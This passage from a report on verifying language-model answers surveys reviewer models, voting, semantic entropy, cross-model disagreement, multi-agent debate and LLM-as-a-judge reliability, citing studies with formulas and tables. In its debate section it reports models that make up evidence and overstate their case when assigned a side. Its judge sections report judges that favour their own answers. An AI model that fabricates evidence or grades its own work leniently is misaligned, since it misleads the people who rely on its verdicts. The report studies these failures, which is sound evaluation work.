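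Different models also tend to make the same errors when predicting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Surprising events can't explain the difference, because they push people's forecasts in the same wrong direction too. Correlated errors also limit panels of model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

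### A stronger reviewer or a more different one

A reviewer can miss an author's error because it makes many errors itself, or because it tends to make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of false claims that the author and the reviewer accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

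false agreement = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if their errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Dividing false agreement by e₁ gives the share of the author's errors that the reviewer misses.

The table applies the formula to an author model that accepts 20 per cent of false claims. The error rates are invented, but Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations, which are 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

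| Reviewer | False claims it accepts | Correlation | Both accept | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |

If two reviewers are equally accurate, the one from a different family than the model that wrote the answer catches more errors. But halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than changing its family, and a less accurate reviewer from a different family is worse than a reviewer from the same family that is as accurate as the model that wrote the answer.

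The benefit of changing families was even smaller in the actual data, which covered 15 open models with up to 405 billion weights. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal state. With one type of classifier, false agreement was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another, it was 8.4 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. The models judged short, fixed claims and wrote no reasoning, so these figures may not apply to a reviewer that works through a long answer.

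These results favour the more able reviewer when the candidates differ clearly in ability, and the one from a different family when they are about equal. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, larger reviewers consistently rejected fewer right answers, but they didn't consistently accept fewer wrong ones. For an author that is already right 98 per cent of the time, rejecting fewer right answers may matter more than catching more wrong ones.

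Choosing a reviewer is harder when the strongest available model wrote the answer, because any different model will be weaker. A weaker reviewer may reject correct answers that it could not have produced, while a fresh instance of the original model may repeat the mistake. Song's mixed pair suggests using both if the aim is to find as many errors as possible.

On factual questions, knowledge of the subject can matter more than general ability, so a model with more of that knowledge may correct an error even if it is weaker at mathematics or programming. Because pairs of models vary so much, measuring each candidate checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate on the first model's answers is a better way to choose one than relying on its developer's name or general ranking.

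## Can repeated answers, voting or debate expose a confident error?

The simplest alternative to a review is to ask the author model the same question again in a new conversation and see whether the answers agree. A second answer takes about as much compute as a review. If any disagreement counts as a flag, this method has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, just as a review does.

Suppose the author that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 questions, and its other 50 errors fall by chance among the remaining 950. Asking it each question a second time flags none of the 50 stable errors. On the other 950 questions, the second answer is right 94.7 per cent of the time, so it contradicts at least 47 of the 50 varying errors and about 5 per cent of the right answers. Asking again therefore has a catch rate of about 47 per cent and a false-alarm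 rate of 5 per cent, compared with 60 and 10 per cent for the reviewer in the earlier example.

If all the errors varied from one answer to the next, asking again would catch at least 90 per cent of them with 10 per cent false alarms, many more than that reviewer catches at the same false-alarm rate. It would catch none if the model repeated every error.

### Voting and semantic entropy

With three or more answers, a system can return the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites an early gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Recent models have less to gain on such problems. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models, and nine votes raised their average on GSM8K from 87.9 to 91.0 per cent.

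Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, given enough votes, voting almost always finds the right answer if the model gives it more often than any other single answer, even if it gets less than half of the votes. By the same reasoning, extra votes do harm when a wrong answer is the most likely one. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

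Voting always returns an answer, even when the votes are widely split. Semantic entropy measures the split and can serve as a warning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times at a temperature above zero.
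2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. If each answer implies the other, they go into the same cluster.
3. A program calculates the share pᵢ of answers in each cluster, and from these the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a model says ten times where Michael Bloomberg was born.

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | "Boston"; "He was born in Boston, Massachusetts" | 6 | 0.6 |
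| New York City | "New York City"; "Bloomberg was born in New York City" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Medford | "Medford, Massachusetts" | 1 | 0.1 |

The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 3.3 if they all meant something different. Clustering is needed because a program that compared only the words would count ten differently worded sentences naming Boston as ten different answers. In this example, the vote returns the right answer, and the entropy shows that the model often gives another.

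### Errors that come back every time

If the model had said New York City ten times, the vote would have been unanimous and the entropy zero. Tan and colleagues, who defined self-consistent errors, tested semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while the model words some of its right answers in ways that differ in meaning, which makes the errors look more certain than the right answers.

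The same experiment allows a rough comparison with review, because the models also judged whether their own answers were true. Semantic entropy was better at finding varying errors in all eight combinations of model and question set. The model's own judgment was better at finding self-consistent errors in seven of the eight, though its scores there were only 0.53 to 0.75. Semantic entropy needed ten extra answers, whereas the judgment needed one short call. The two methods fail on different errors, so a short review can help even when repeated answers agree.

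### Why correlated votes add so little

If three voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³, the chance that at least two are right). But three answers from the same model are seldom independent, because some questions are hard for it every time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a beta-binomial model to allow for this. Each question has its own chance q that a vote is right, and q averages p over all the questions. The correlation ρ describes how much q varies. At ρ = 0, q is the same for every question. At ρ = 1, the voters are either all right or all wrong, and voting changes nothing. Between these extremes, q follows a beta distribution with

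α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

For three voters, the chance of a right majority is the average of 3q² − 2q³. The two averages it requires are

E[q²] = p² + ρp(1 − p) and E[q³] = E[q²] × (ps + 2)/(s + 2).

If each answer has probability p = 0.8 of being right and the correlation between answers is ρ = 0.95, two given answers are both right with probability 0.792, and all three are right with probability 0.788. The majority is therefore right with probability 3 × 0.792 − 2 × 0.788 = 0.800. The other rows of the table come from the same formula.

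| Correlation | One voter | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% |

Adding voters also helps only up to a point, because a large jury gets a question wrong whenever q, each voter's chance of answering it correctly, is below one half. With an average accuracy p of 0.8 and a correlation between voters of only 1/6, this happens on 6.25 per cent of questions, however many voters are added.

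Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between one model's repeated votes on which of two responses was better. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 points, while those from the beta-binomial model were off by less than 1 point. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. The correlations might be lower for factual questions, which the study didn't include.

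### Disagreement between models as a warning

When one model repeats an error, a different model may give another answer, though the previous section showed that models often share mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn such disagreement into a score. They start from the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers:

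- aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the author model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the author model's answers and those of a group of models
- epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is high when the author model's answers vary. Epistemic uncertainty is high when its answers differ more from other models' answers than from each other. Suppose the author model always answers that Bloomberg was born in New York City, one other model always agrees, and three others always answer Boston. If answers with the same meaning have similarity 1 and all others 0, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.75.

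The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one, so both methods used ten answers. On every task, total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better on average than the model's own consistency did. Its AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the models withheld the fifth of their HotpotQA answers with the highest total uncertainty, 69.2 per cent of the rest were right, compared with 66.2 per cent when they withheld answers based only on the model's own consistency.

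Some systems save money by consulting a second model only when the first one's answers vary. This skips the errors that the first model repeats consistently, where a second model is most needed. Among the 5 per cent of answers on which models were most consistent, Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models disagreed significantly more when the answer was wrong.

The method is far from a reliable detector. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It works best when a question has one right answer, because models asked for any politician born in New York City can disagree and all be right. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the researchers tried more complex ways of assembling the group of models, but taking models from different companies worked best.

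A second model can also help without writing an answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a small classifier to spot errors from the second model's internal state. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier using only Qwen's internal state had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, and adding that of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845. The method needs access to the models' internal states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

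#### Checking one sentence at a time

A long answer can contain one false sentence among many true ones. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, Amazon, 2025) therefore describes a system, FINCH-ZK, that compares answers sentence by sentence. FINCH-ZK rewords the question in several ways and collects sample answers from several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each sample. A sample counts 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. If six of ten equally weighted samples contradict a sentence, two support it and two do neither, the sentence scores 0.7. Another model rewrites the suspicious sentences and then revises the whole answer.

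On 847 responses that people had checked for errors, FINCH-ZK caught 53.2 per cent of the faulty ones, and 83.8 per cent of the responses it flagged were faulty. When all the samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet, it caught 51.8 per cent, and 77.2 per cent of the responses it flagged were faulty. Sampling from other models therefore mainly reduced false alarms, and the system still missed almost half of the faulty responses.

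The researchers also compared correction with voting on 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Voting, same model | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Voting, several models | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| FINCH-ZK | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Claude gained only eight questions from FINCH-ZK, which could be luck. Llama gained more, and voting among several models also helped Llama but not Claude. Llama may simply have benefited from stronger models' answers.

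### Does debate add anything to voting?

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. After one or more rounds, they usually vote. Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported gains over a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But a debate among three instances over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair test would compare it with a vote among nine separate answers.

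Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison with their 23 models, on 100 questions of each kind.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Voting was significantly better than debate on everyday knowledge, and the other differences between them could be due to chance. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each instance has to read what the others wrote. Across 80 teams of different models, debate also scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among the same models.

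Technical faults can make debate look worse than it is. Reasoning models write so much that a debate can fill the context before they give a final answer, and the scoring program then counts the empty reply as wrong. In one such case, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24 per cent with a short context limit and 82 per cent with a longer one. In Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points before they fixed this problem, and the gap was 0.06 points afterwards. Earlier studies that didn't check for empty replies may have underrated debate.

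Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. Suppose a debater's belief consists of three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It hears one other debater with the same belief and adds a count for whatever that debater answers. With probability 0.6 its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

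0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The debaters move closer together, but on average they don't move closer to the truth.

The proof assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If good reasoning persuades more often than bad reasoning, debate can raise accuracy. To show how much this could matter, the researchers used the answer key to stop debaters from abandoning right answers. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 82 to 84 per cent over seven tasks, against 76.9 per cent for a simple vote among five answers. They also tried a method that didn't use the key, letting debaters keep an answer that matched the majority. This improved ordinary debate, but the best average was still slightly below the simple vote's.

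#### How debaters lose right answers

Debate could be most useful when one debater has the right answer and the others share a wrong one, because a vote would return the wrong one. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in which debaters were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it. Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

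In a group of one Llama and two Mistral instances, accuracy on academic questions fell from 40.0 per cent for a vote on the first answers to 28.0 per cent after debate. With one instance of each of the three models, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent. Telling the debaters that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the harmful changes.

Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite balance in their newer models, with 7.6 per cent of answers changing for the better and 4.0 per cent for the worse. The mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found, on a set of yes/no questions, that longer debates can do harm.

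Debating models may abandon right answers because the extra text confuses them, as well as because they conform. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared ten debating instances of a small model with ten that revised their answers alone, each group voting at the end. A third group read reasoning about unrelated problems. On difficult arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3 per cent after revising alone, 31.3 per cent with the unrelated reasoning and 20.7 per cent after debate. Debaters abandoned right answers 70 per cent of the time from one round to the next, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5 per cent of the time, so the extra text probably confused them more than the majority swayed them. The researchers also limited each reply on these problems to 350 tokens, which left little room to work through what the others had written.

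On academic questions, Qwen2.5-7B debaters adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Agreement within the group was 90.1 per cent with debate, compared with 81.7 per cent when instances revised their answers alone. But accuracy was lower with debate, at 60.7 per cent compared with 66.7 per cent. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same agreement among answers that the instances wrote separately.

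#### Tasks where discussion helped

In some tests, debate has been more accurate than voting with the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product features that the descriptions didn't state. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9 per cent of the time and voting 86.7 per cent.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to review, in which two different models decide whether a response by GPT-4 contains a mistake. The models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. When each had to defend an assigned side, they made up evidence and overstated their case. When told to reach consensus, they dropped useful objections. In a third version, they had to quote evidence, which a program checked against the text, and point out weaknesses in their own arguments. A judge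 model then decided.

The score was F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the collaborative version averaged 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 62.1 for the competitive version. The collaborative version also scored higher than voting with up to 28 calls. Pairing GPT-4o-mini with the much weaker Mistral Small lowered the average to 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

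F2 weights recall more heavily than precision, so a reviewer that flags many responses can score well despite raising many false alarms. Judging by the published scores, the collaborative debate caught every faulty mathematics response in one run, but about 36 per cent of its flags were false alarms. To save computation, the method skips the debate whenever the two models' first verdicts agree, so the models never debate a mistake that both of them miss.

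## How reliable are language models as judges of correctness?

Many developers use language models to grade the output of other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, because people are slower and cost more. These judges often agree with human graders more than 80 per cent of the time. People cite such figures as evidence that a model can check an answer, though many of the figures come from tasks that are easier than reviewing a confidently wrong answer.

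Judges do three tasks that are easy to confuse. The table illustrates each one with a question that asks for a politician born in New York City.

| Task | What the judge receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | "Hillary Clinton" and "Donald Trump" | Which answer is better |
| Grading against a reference | "Hillary Clinton" and a list of correct answers | Whether the answer matches the reference |
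| Judging a lone answer | "Hillary Clinton" | Whether the answer is true |

A reviewer usually has to judge a confidently wrong answer without an answer key or a second answer to compare it with.

### From preferred answers to correct ones

LLM-as-a-judge began as a cheap substitute for asking people which chatbot's answers they preferred. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person's choice 85 per cent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 per cent.

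GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70 per cent of comparisons between models of similar quality, and on nearly all comparisons between a strong model and a weak one. People's votes measured preference, which depends on qualities such as relevance and creativity as well as accuracy, so a person may well prefer a wrong answer that is clearly written to a correct one that is hard to follow.

Some agreement happens by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and argue that researchers should correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the adjusted agreement described earlier:

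κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each of the two raters uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Norman and colleagues report that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They put chance agreement at one third because there are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer and tie), but these figures give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably explain the difference, because the 85 per cent excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas the reported kappa appears to include them. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 agreed with people only 66 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.49.

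Two people agreed 63 per cent of the time when ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The low kappa on MT-Bench therefore reflects how often people disagree about which answer is better, and doesn't show that models are worse than people at this task. Because of that disagreement, people's votes can't establish whether a judge recognises a correct answer.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o chose correctly 56.6 per cent of the time, even with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. It scored 75.0 per cent on mathematics but only about 51 per cent on knowledge questions, where guessing would give 50.

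Newer judges do far better. The table gives some of the results that Norman and colleagues obtained with a different prompt.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
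| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

These judges score almost equally well on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench the best make about a tenth as many mistakes as the worst. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B is fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a reviewer by its agreement with human preferences could therefore pick one that recognises correct answers little better than chance.

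The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so GPT-5.4 and other reasoning models may be better judges than they were in these tests. Some open models now also score highly on JudgeBench. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports 93.5 per cent for Kimi-K3 and 90.9 per cent for Qwen 3.6-27B, but only 71.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A judge that picks the correct answer in 96 per cent of pairs may catch a smaller share of wrong answers when it sees them one at a time. If it chooses by rating both answers and taking the higher-rated one, its accuracy on pairs equals its AUROC, and the rough conversion used earlier for code reviews gives its catch rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a judge that is right on 96.4 per cent of pairs would catch about 82 per cent of wrong answers shown alone, and one that is right on 66.7 per cent would catch about 15 per cent. Both estimates are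 probably too high, because the two answers in a pair address the same question, whereas a reviewer has to apply one passing mark to answers on every subject.

### Stable verdicts can still be biased

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in 65.0 per cent of cases and Claude-v1's in 23.8 per cent. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0 per cent of cases.

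Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and defined position bias as

position bias = |P(first) − 0.5|

where P(first) is the share of verdicts in favour of the first answer. An unbiased judge scores 0, and a judge that always picks the same position scores 0.5. They also repeated the comparisons to see how stable the verdicts were, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

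| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2.2% |

Getting the same verdict twice is poor evidence that the verdict is right. Qwen 3 8B gave the most stable verdicts of all the judges tested, and it also had the largest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly stable, but its verdicts would not depend on which answer was correct.

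The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments, and it can't be used on a single answer, which has no order to swap. A judge of single answers may instead have a constant tendency to approve or to object. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this tendency, so measuring it requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

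Judges may also favour long answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of an existing list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 8.7 per cent. But in the tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

This bias toward longer answers has probably shrunk, but the two tests measure different things. A correlation between length and rating is also hard to interpret, because a longer answer can be better. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that judges rated longer answers higher, but the link effectively disappeared when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the same answers.

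### Judging with and without a reference answer

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when a language model rates answers one at a time, its ratings change from one run to the next and cluster near the top of the scale. If most answers get the same high rating, no cutoff can separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

A judge can also be misled by the answer it is reading. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, including on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. When told to solve the problem before grading, it accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20, and its own working often contained the same mistake as the answer it was grading. Failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing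 the answers and was then given that solution as a reference.

A reference answer the judge writes itself helps only if the judge can answer the question. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) compared judges' verdicts with human labels of which answers were correct, partly on business and finance questions. Judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and giving them a correct reference written by a person helped. A judge with a stable false belief would write the same error into its reference.

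*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much outside information helps. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate c and the share of right answers that the judge accepts, 1 − f. Doubling this score and subtracting 1 gives c − f, and the gain from rejecting flagged answers depends on that difference.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | c − f |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | 0.919 | 0.84 |
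| Background knowledge | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.29 |

The reviewer in the earlier worked example had c − f = 0.5, so it was considerably better than this judge without a reference. With a reference, the judge's false-alarm rate was 4.4 per cent, which implies a catch rate of about 88 per cent. But the low false-alarm rate was easy to achieve because a correct answer repeated the reference.

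Grading against a reference also works fairly well on longer answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers, and people also graded GPT-4o's answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of the answers. People accepted 72.0 per cent of them and the judge accepted 62.1 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379, or 55.3 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The judge rejected 97 per cent of the answers that people rejected (27.1 out of 28.0) and 15 per cent of those they accepted (10.8 out of 72.0). Many of these false alarms may have been answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific. *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language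 teaching, reports a similar kappa of 0.746 for its best judge, with 91.1 per cent agreement.

References can mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge checking summaries flagged correct sentences as errors somewhat more often when it was also given a reference summary, although under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance. References still help with judging overall quality. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge chose between two pieces of writing, and on one task its agreement with people fell from 92 to 56 per cent when it had no reference.

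A judge may also fail to follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them. The judges often ignored this instruction when a replacement conflicted with what they had learned in training. A reviewer with a stable false belief might therefore keep approving the error even when given the correct answer. Some of the replacements were implausible, so judges may follow genuine references more often.

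### Asking about something more specific

A judge's performance can depend heavily on what it is asked to assess. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain why a system of rules had denied a request. In one case, US public-housing rules excluded a family because its assets were above the limit and because it owned a suitable home. One model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but the rules would still exclude the family after it reduced its assets.

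Three judges each rated the truth of the reasons in 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5, and gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that named a real reason for the denial from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). They also barely separated explanations that could get the request approved from those that couldn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62), though that result doesn't measure how well the judges recognised truth, because a true reason can still be useless to the applicant.

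The judges also answered the more specific question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On this question, GPT-6 Luna's ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B's with 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B's with 0.67. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC was also 0.97 when this was the only question in the prompt.

The specific question gave the judges something they could work out from the case, though Qwen3.8-27B improved much less than the other two. The improvement also may not carry over to isolated facts such as Hillary Clinton's birthplace, which a judge can't work out from the answer.

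Judges can also flag a wrong answer for the wrong reason. A judge might reject "Hillary Clinton" by claiming that she never held elected office. The flag would count towards the judge's catch rate, but the objection is false, and a revision based on it could leave the error about her birthplace in place. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores the judge's reason as well as the flag. Studies that count only flags may overstate how many errors a judge identifies well enough to correct.

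### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own answers above equally good answers by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues compared models' win rates under model judges and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

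Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate bias from quality with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's rating = a + b × human rating + g × own

where "own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others. The coefficient b measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and g is the bonus that the judge gives its own work.

In one of their illustrations, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25 (take a as 0). If people rate two answers 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If people rate the judge's own answer only 0.2 and the other answer still 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.41, almost the same as the other, and a simple comparison of its ratings would show no bias. If people rate the judge's answer 0.8, the judge gives it 0.89, which is 0.49 more than the other answer, but only 0.25 of that gap is bias.

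The study applied the method to 5,364 answers by nine models, and three trained people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger than usual on logical correctness, the part of the rating that covers factual accuracy.

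The overall bias was small, about 0.02, but average ratings were mostly between 0.90 and 1, so it could still change which of two good models ranked higher. It would less often change a verdict on whether a single answer is true.

The method depends on the human ratings. If the judge's scores reflect a real difference in quality that people miss, the regression counts that difference as bias. The three raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81 per cent of the time. Replacing the human ratings with those of judges from other model families gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the measured bias comes from differences the raters missed.

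A judge can approve its own errors even without this preference. It may repeat the mistake that produced the answer, or rate the answer more leniently because it appears as the judge's own previous turn (the self-attribution bias described earlier). Subtracting the estimated bonus g would correct a ranking of models, but it wouldn't help the judge recognise an error that it also makes.

### The case against judges and the case for them

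Critics argue that researchers adopted judges before establishing what the scores mean. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring the intended thing). They note that researchers usually validate judges by comparing them with human ratings, which are often weak themselves.

One example from Chehbouni and colleagues is SummEval, a widely used set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies of judges used other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. Agreement between such scores is weak evidence that the judge and the human raters assessed the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also note that judges' explanations often look plausible even when they are wrong, so a convincing explanation shouldn't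 reassure a user much.

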